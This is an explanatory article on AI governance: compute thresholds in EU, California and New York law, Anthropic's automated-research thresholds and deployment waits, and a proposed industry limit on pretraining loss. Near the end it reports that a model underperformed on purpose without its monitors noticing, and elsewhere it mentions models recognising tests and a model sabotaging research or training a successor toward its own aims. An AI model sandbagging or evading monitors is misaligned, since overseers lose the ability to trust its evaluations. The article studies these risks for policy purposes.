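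That recognition can be slow. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the rate of progress is itself a threshold if the company observes or expects it and automated research is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks after that date. At a doubled rate of progress, effective compute would have grown almost fourfold in those 16 weeks.

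The threshold is hard to judge partly because it depends on a trend, which takes several models to establish. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's findings that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. The disagreement lasted only days, but a company that waited for unambiguous evidence could lose months.

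### Tests during training

Much of the growth between two models happens inside a single training run. Suppose a company's last model fell just short of triggering the alarm, and its next run will use 16 times as much effective compute. If the run lasts 100 days at a constant speed, the new model passes its predecessor's effective compute within a week and reaches four times that amount on day 25, when Anthropic's original rule would have required a test.

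Anthropic intended its sixfold margin to let training continue safely during testing. But in this example, the model reaches the edge of the margin on day 38. If the tests take 20 business days, the results arrive on day 53, 15 days too late. The company would have to pause the run, start testing earlier or use tests that take less than two weeks.

A partly trained model is also hard to test because, as Anthropic recognised in 2023, it has not yet gone through all its fine-tuning and may do worse than its compute would suggest. The company promised to fine-tune such models before testing them, and thought it might have to complete the full fine-tuning at higher levels of danger. Fine-tuning first makes each test more accurate but slower, and the delay uses up more of the margin if training continues.

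A developer can save time by running quick tests first. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could start with multiple-choice questions and run a more thorough test only if the model did well. The EU's lighter tests at trigger points could serve the same purpose. But quick tests can only screen for dangers someone has already thought of, so a developer still needs the broad tests before it puts a much stronger model to use.

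### Waiting before internal use

Companies usually use a model internally before they release it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that tests just before release therefore come too late to address some risks. Employees could misuse the model, a misaligned model could do damage inside the company, and a thief could steal the weights. METR recommends earlier tests, stronger security throughout development and better forecasts of a model's capabilities before training.

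Delaying only the public release can leave these risks in place. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against such delays unless the company also delays development and its own use of the model. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months.

Anthropic has since decided that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Its chief executive, Amodei, announced this in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had argued for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

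The 14-day wait is too short for a full round of tests under the EU's guidance, since it contains only ten business days. The company could begin testing before training ends, but it would be testing an unfinished model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for a full round and some repairs. It would also take up roughly half to three-quarters of the 3.8 months in which effective compute grows fourfold if the rate of progress doubles, so a law requiring it would constrain companies that want to keep that pace.

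The 14-day wait also restricts only capabilities research. Employees can still use the model for other work, and someone could steal it. The wait makes the company safer only if testers use the time to look for problems and can extend the wait when they find one.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would pass between the start of rapid AI self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take an international agreement and many years of slower progress.

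In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had suggested a much longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would be allowed to automate AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The delay would slow the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, and postpone when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to serve its own aims.

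In Anthropic's example, a nine-month-old model has about a fifth of the effective compute of the newest one at the normal rate of growth, and about one twenty-seventh at double that rate. The restriction therefore becomes stricter as progress speeds up, so a fixed wait would put the most pressure on companies when they had the least time to test. Nine months is only the group's best guess, and nobody has tried it.

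## Training compute as the legal trigger for safety duties

Company testing policies are mostly voluntary, but the European Union, California and New York legally require some safety work from developers of the most powerful models. All three identify those models mainly by training compute. A law that requires testing before release has to identify the models it covers before anyone has tested them.

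### Why lawmakers chose compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from a group of researchers, lists practical advantages of compute as a legal trigger. There are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it. A developer can estimate it before building the model, and the data centre's operator may be able to confirm the figure. Compute also depends on physical chips, which are much easier to control than data or ideas. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that these chips come from a concentrated supply chain and that governments can detect them or restrict access to them.

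These advantages would matter little if compute were unrelated to ability. Scaling laws showed that more compute predictably lowered the loss, and a lower loss usually came with more skill. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, compute was a reasonable proxy for ability when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pretraining then made up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining consistently produced stronger models.

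The thresholds are easier to picture as models. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal ratio from Chinchilla, the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D becomes C ≈ 120 × N². A model at the threshold therefore has √(C/120) parameters. The last column assumes the same computing speed as the Commission's H100 example:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | H100 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
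| 10²³ | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 57,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 5.7 million |
| 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 57 million |

A developer with 25,000 of these chips would take about three months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $114 million, so few organisations could do it by accident or in secret. A smaller model, with 290 billion parameters, would also reach 10²⁶ FLOP if it were trained on 200 tokens per parameter.

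### What each threshold triggers

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Act's compute thresholds. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine whether a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose.

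The law requires developers to test any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Signing the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Models above the threshold are only presumed to pose systemic risk, so a developer can argue that its model does not. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute.

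California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review.

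SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose their testing. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risks and publish a summary of the results when it releases a new frontier model, but it still chooses the tests. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a standard that a model must meet before release.

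According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators amended an earlier version of the bill to drop a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raise the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and exclude models below the compute threshold. Because of the last change, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls outside the law's definition regardless of its capabilities.

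New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California expanded its AI rules in September 2026 but did not make testing compulsory. SB 813 provides for government-approved organisations to audit developers that request it, and a court may consider such an audit if someone later sues over harm from AI. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. Later that month, the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed state agencies to speed up this work and recommend stronger measures.

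The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. Most of these proposals would take effect only if the legislature turned them into law. If the standards did apply to every AI company, the compute threshold would matter much less than it does under SB 53.

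### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people usually overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and some used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the statement. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figures include post-training, so they are not low because it was left out.

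Kaplan made the same point that day in his article on measuring capabilities. 机器之心 reports that he attributed so much of the recent growth in ability to algorithmic progress that pretraining loss now indicates ability far better than total training compute does. He thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI development, but much of it goes into experiments, so the total for one model does not show how much compute the company used to learn how to train it.

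The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, SB 53 still covers the Claude models with the most dangerous skills. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. A new model as capable as Fable 5 would then need about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the threshold California and New York set. These are an outsider's guesses, and Anthropic has not published figures for individual models.

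McCandlish also said that because the rules relied only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, they did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is hard to hide. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, had estimated that leading models used roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That is more than ten times what most of the year's Claude models used. Outsiders can see that a company has a huge data centre, but not how it divides the chips between training, experiments and serving customers. A regulator would need access to the company's records, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* warns that some companies may not track the exact compute of a training run.

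Proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips could be less effective if a frontier model needs less compute than the negotiators assumed, because a smaller cluster that nobody monitors might be enough to train one.

### Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵

Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. The company believes it trains models more efficiently than most of its competitors and so has more models between the two thresholds. For that reason, McCandlish expects the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more, which he considers reasonable.

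Sacks objects that the lower threshold would apply far beyond the frontier. In October, he criticised a federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes his warning that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November, he added that rich companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, which would help established laboratories against their rivals.

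This objection has some force because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $11 million at $2 per chip-hour, which many startups could afford. But a revenue test would exempt most of them, and Anthropic's recommendation, as McCandlish describes it, applies only to large developers. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the law keeps the revenue test and how high it sets the threshold.

A lower threshold would also go out of date. Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to match a given model by a factor of 10 each year, so a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today could be matched with 10²⁵ in a year. At that rate, a legislature that needs a year to amend a law might only just keep up. At the ends of Ho's range, the same reduction would take about seven months or a little over three years.

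Growing training budgets push more models over any fixed threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with GPT-4 in March 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many models that are no longer remarkable while missing efficient new ones.

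### A first filter or a poor measure of risk

Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and concluded that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes both claims. The Claude disclosure supports the first claim well but is weaker evidence for the second, since the models may have been safe and Anthropic tested them anyway.

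*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes several ways for a capable model to stay below a compute threshold, drawing partly on work by Pistillo and Villalobos. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose the large model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one took 3 × 10²⁵. If the law counts only the compute used to train the small model, that model falls below the 10²⁶ threshold, although it could not exist without the large one. Epoch AI notes that current rules often leave out the compute used for distillation and for generating synthetic data.

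Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, so a developer could add a dangerous skill to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and raise the total only to about 9.1 × 10²⁵. Compute used at test time does not count towards the total, although it can greatly improve a model's performance.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* raises two more problems that better accounting would not fix. Different kinds of models, such as those for text and images, use very different amounts of compute. The risk from a model also depends on how many people use it and for what, which training compute does not determine.

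Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a threshold should be used only to identify models that may be risky enough to deserve attention. Crossing it would lead to notification, model evaluations and risk assessments, and the results would help determine which safeguards the model needs. They also want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly suggests that compute may work best as a low-cost first filter and should not be used alone.

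*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, so a compute threshold spares the rest of the industry the regulatory burden. *Beyond Training* (2026) criticises thresholds for ignoring computation at test time, but still considers them useful for finding potentially capable models during training.

This defence handles false positives much better than false negatives. If a harmless model crosses the compute threshold, its developer has to run some unnecessary tests, which then show that the model is harmless. But the law never requires the tests that would reveal the danger of a model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler's scheme therefore works only if the threshold is low enough to catch nearly every model that could be dangerous, and by Anthropic's own account, 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer low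 enough.

### Other triggers and what they miss

The table applies four possible triggers to five invented models. "Yes" means that the developer would have the full set of duties:

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | 10²⁵ FLOP and $500 million revenue | 10²⁵ FLOP alone | Less than a year behind the best general scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's efficient leading model | 6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
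| New company's leading model, with little revenue so far | 2 × 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small company's model, distilled from a leading one | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No | Yes |
| Large company's weak model, trained inefficiently | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| University's specialised biology model | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No | No |

The last column follows the definition of frontier AI in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. It is the only trigger in the table that covers the distilled model, and it exempts the weak one. But nobody knows a model's score until most of its training is over, and by then the developer's staff may already be using the model. The developer may also be the only party able to run the benchmarks, and it would have a reason to get a low score.

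*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using capability tests to adjust a compute threshold, not to replace it. It argues that tests cannot be the main trigger because they may miss unknown risks, but that they can help a regular panel of experts decide where to set the threshold. For example, the panel could test the most capable models just below the threshold and lower it if one proved dangerous. Regulators would need the power to change the threshold quickly and access to models that the law does not yet cover.

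*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests counting inference compute too, by taking a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute per task. If the weights were 1 for training and 0.5 for inference, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that uses 10¹⁵ FLOP on a task would score 26 + 7.5 = 33.5. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that uses 10¹⁷ FLOP on a task would get the same score. But users can increase inference compute after release, so a law would have to specify a budget for it in advance.

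Revenue is easy to check and protects small firms, but it is weak evidence about any particular model. A new company can raise enough money for a frontier training run long before it earns $500 million a year, as in the second row of the table. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* judged generic thresholds based on the developer generally undesirable. California nevertheless uses revenue alongside compute. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, lists which companies to cover among the choices the state still faces as it implements SB 53.

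Spending is closer than training compute to what matters. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (ETO AGORA), a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning passed a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million, adjusted for inflation, at average cloud prices. But as chips improve, the same money buys more compute, so a test based on spending becomes looser every year. A law could instead count everything a company spends on AI research, including experiments. That would cover a developer like Anthropic however efficient its final training runs became, but it would still miss a small company that copied a leading model cheaply.

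None of these triggers covers the biology model in the table, because its danger comes from what it learned and not from its size or general ability. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold of 10²⁶. That threshold would have covered the model, but it triggered only a reporting duty, and it existed only because someone had identified biology as a danger in advance.

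## Pretraining loss as a shared limit on development

A developer that learns to train more efficiently can stay below a compute threshold while its models keep improving, as Anthropic did with most of its 2026 models. Pretraining loss avoids this problem because it measures the result of pretraining rather than the resources used. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Over the next two weeks, METR analysed the figures OpenAI had published with the proposal, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures and three objections.

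### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI had not published its loss figures before. Pachocki admitted that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German account of the proposal, lists the abilities he connects with each level of loss on OpenAI's code:

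| Model | Loss per token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful written reasoning, which led to the reasoning models |
| Current models | below 0.8 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A more recent model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| None yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

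Soon after OpenAI's staff switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring can improve as fast. By November, OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心.

Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because models soon reach the top scores on benchmarks, while loss has remained a usable measure since GPT-3.5. Loss also reflects a broad range of skills in one number, including skills nobody has thought to test. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own. Loss would still track progress if AI systems did most of the research, since any better pretraining method would lower it.

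The table makes loss look more informative than it was at the time. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit between 0.68 and 0.70 could make developers stop and look for new dangers, but for the same reason it wouldn't show them where to look.

Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then set the next limit and the next milestone. They would also agree on how to evaluate such models, and on how to look for flaws in each other's safety cases (the arguments that a model is safe) by the time anyone first uses the models.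 Pachocki wants this because he expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising tests and training.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not give a value or a starting date for the first limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless called Pachocki's essay the most important thing the company had published in a while.

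### Comparing losses between companies

As Davidmanheim objected on the day of the proposal, a limit on loss per token would favour Anthropic, whose tokenizer cuts text into smaller pieces than OpenAI's. Suppose that two companies measure their models on the same million bytes of computer code, with these invented results:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 350,000 |
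| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Total loss (loss × tokens) | 190,000 | 196,000 |
| Total in bits (divided by ln 2, or 0.693) | 274,000 | 283,000 |
| Bits per byte | 0.274 | 0.283 |

Company B's tokenizer cuts the text into 1.4 times as many pieces as company A's. A loss limit of 0.70 per token for company A, or about 0.25 bits per byte, is therefore equivalent to a limit of 0.50 per token for company B. Applying the 0.70 limit to both would stop company B and let company A continue, even though company A's model predicts the text slightly better.

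*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) gives this dependence on the tokenizer as one reason not to use loss as a limit at all. Several OpenAI employees replied to critics that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers is easy. They are right that the adjustment is easy. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that it is bad manners for a company that wants a common rule to leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

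The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI measures loss on its private code, which it is unlikely to share with a competitor, and a public text may end up in someone's training data. GPT-6.2 Astra's published loss is 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2's is 0.237. For tokenizers alone to explain that difference, Anthropic's would have to produce more than three times as many tokens from the same text, so most of the gap must come from the texts or the units.

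An outside body could collect text written after every model's training cutoff and measure each model's loss on it. It would need fresh text for each generation of models, and would have to remeasure some older models on that text to keep results comparable across generations.

### A faster fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Cunningham published an analysis of OpenAI's figures on 24 November. They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration ranged from four to ten times depending on how they fitted the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026),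 a Swedish news report.

These rates determine how much time companies would have to agree on a first limit. Starting from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732 in November, simple extrapolation gives:

| Rate of fall | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year | 17 months | 28 months |
| 0.156 a year | 2.5 months | 4 months |

The faster rate is based on less than a year of data, and nobody knows whether it will last. That depends partly on what caused it. METR's separate study of Anthropic attributed most of that company's recent speed-up to help from AI. If the same is true at OpenAI, the loss could keep falling quickly as the models improve.

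gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, in about March 2026, it finished a model with the codename Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its pretraining problems, the company could also use computing capacity that it had not yet put into a large pretraining run, and train a few larger models in quick succession. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the hypothesis that any other must beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. If gw is right, part of the acceleration is a backlog that OpenAI can use up only once.

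Pachocki points out that the curve is also hard to read because nobody knows the irreducible loss, the lowest value the loss can reach, and a small improvement near that value could correspond to a large advance. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 removed 35% of the excess loss if the irreducible loss is 0.50, and 70% if it is 0.70. Equal reductions in loss may therefore represent very different amounts of progress, so limits at 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 would not necessarily be evenly spaced in any way that matters for safety.

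### Why benchmarks did not speed up in the same way

If loss measures general ability, a sevenfold acceleration should appear in benchmark scores too. METR found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own index. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, notes that the companies' benchmark trends sped up at other times. The slope of OpenAI's best scores on the Epoch index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. OpenAI's scores therefore accelerated while its loss was almost flat. When the loss began falling faster more than a year later, the scores did not accelerate again.

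Techkoll reports that three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for instance to reason at length or check their work. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores without changing the base model's loss, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from better use of tokens until 2025 and mainly from better base models in 2026, the index could have risen steadily throughout. METR published this as a note, which receives less review than its reports, and calls it only a possible explanation. Comparing the models when all of them have to answer without reasoning at length would be one way to test it.

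### Doubts about the measurement

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible.

Ord is concerned that OpenAI measures loss on code, and developers have trained recent models more heavily on code. The loss on code could then fall quickly while the models improved much less at predicting other text. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Aether, found some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He measured the losses of 19 open models on web text, on code and on a mixture of other texts. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to his main result. This only partly answers Ord's concern, because each of Ivanov's three collections combined several datasets,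 while OpenAI uses one small dataset from a single company's code. Losses on individual datasets did not always agree so well.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could also have distorted the curve if the company did not correct for it. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens, so each token carries more of the total loss. If it produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 under the old tokenizer, and its improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.05, not the 0.006 in the published figures. Correcting for this would make the curve steeper before 2026 and the acceleration smaller. But the switch came in 2024, so it cannot explain why the loss began to fall faster in 2026.

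### Anthropic's loss figures

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses since its first Claude model. The table gives a selection from 机器之心's report, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index where the report lists them:

| Model | Date | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
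| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's pretraining loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 0.025 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, and about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the strongest unreleased model. METR agrees that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but finds the change less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's loss being fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

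A limit that companies applied only at release would come months after they had begun to use the models for their own research, which is where Pachocki and Kaplan both see the greatest danger. In August, Anthropic had a model with a loss of 0.238, nearly as low as that of its strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, which has a loss of 0.237 and an index score of 179.4. By early December, Anthropic had released neither the August model nor the two that followed. The strongest model that its own staff use has a loss of 0.225.

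### Gains that loss leaves out

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. He objects first that it leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3, for example, have almost the same loss but differ greatly in ability. Pachocki had already conceded that written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. The open question is how fast models would keep improving if companies could not lower the loss further.

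Ivanov estimated this for open models on 30 November. The 19 models in his sample were all reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He converted their base models' losses to a form that does not depend on the tokenizer, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and its release date:

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

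The constant c, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall. If this carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov stresses that the historical rate of gains at a fixed loss may not carry over. Companies that could not lower their loss would put more money and talent into post-training, which could speed up those gains. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic's index score rose at a rate of nearly 16 points a year with no change in loss, more than twice Ivanov's estimate. Large-scale reinforcement learning was new then, however, and easy gains were probably more common.

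As Ivanov points out, a cap that only halved the speed of progress could still be worth having. But models would keep improving under the cap, so developers could not assume they knew how capable a capped model was. They would still need to repeat their tests of dangerous capabilities whenever post-training improved.

### Making a loss look worse

Kaplan's second objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Once a limit exists, a developer benefits from reporting a higher loss, and customers don't pay for a low one. Developers could raise the loss without cheating, because many training methods lead to equally good products and they would have a reason to choose whichever left the base model with the highest loss.

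机器之心 reports several of Kaplan's examples of changes developers could make. They could change how they lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining, a normal step that also lowers the loss. They could train the model on other objectives besides predicting the next token, or replace that objective with another, such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps. They could also let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. After reinforcement learning, the finished model might be as capable as it would have been without these changes.

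In Ivanov's cruder example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, but can otherwise be arbitrarily capable. A milder version would be harder to notice. If a base model gave one correct token in every thousand a probability of 10⁻³⁰, each of those tokens would have a loss of 69, and the average loss would rise by 0.069. A model with a true loss of 0.69, inside Pachocki's window of transformative abilities, would appear to have a loss of 0.76.

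Overconfidence has a similar effect. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (January 2026) finds that perplexity favours a more confident model only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose one model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 60%. Its loss is 0.67. Another model answers 70% correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 95%, so its loss is higher, at 0.93, even though it is more accurate.

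Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, but agrees that a developer could easily manipulate it by sabotaging the result on a particular dataset. Kaplan believes a benchmark index is safer, because a company that wants a lower score must either sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. This may be too optimistic, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, so a company could in principle instruct a model to do badly on the index too.

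An outside evaluator with access to the base model could look at the loss on each token, which would expose a few absurdly low probabilities, and could train the model briefly on text in the right format before measuring the loss again. It would be harder to show that a company had chosen an unusual training objective to stay under the limit, since the company could have had good technical reasons for the choice.

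### Small base models with heavier reinforcement learning

A cap on pretraining could also change which models companies build. Kaplan expects they would take smaller, cheaper base models and train them with much more reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply.

He thinks this would be more dangerous, because heavier reinforcement learning magnifies the harm from any flawed reward. In his comparison of four Claude models, those with stronger base models behaved better, but this doesn't test the substitution. To test it, a developer would have to train a small and a large base model to the same level of ability, using more reinforcement learning for the small one, and compare their behaviour.

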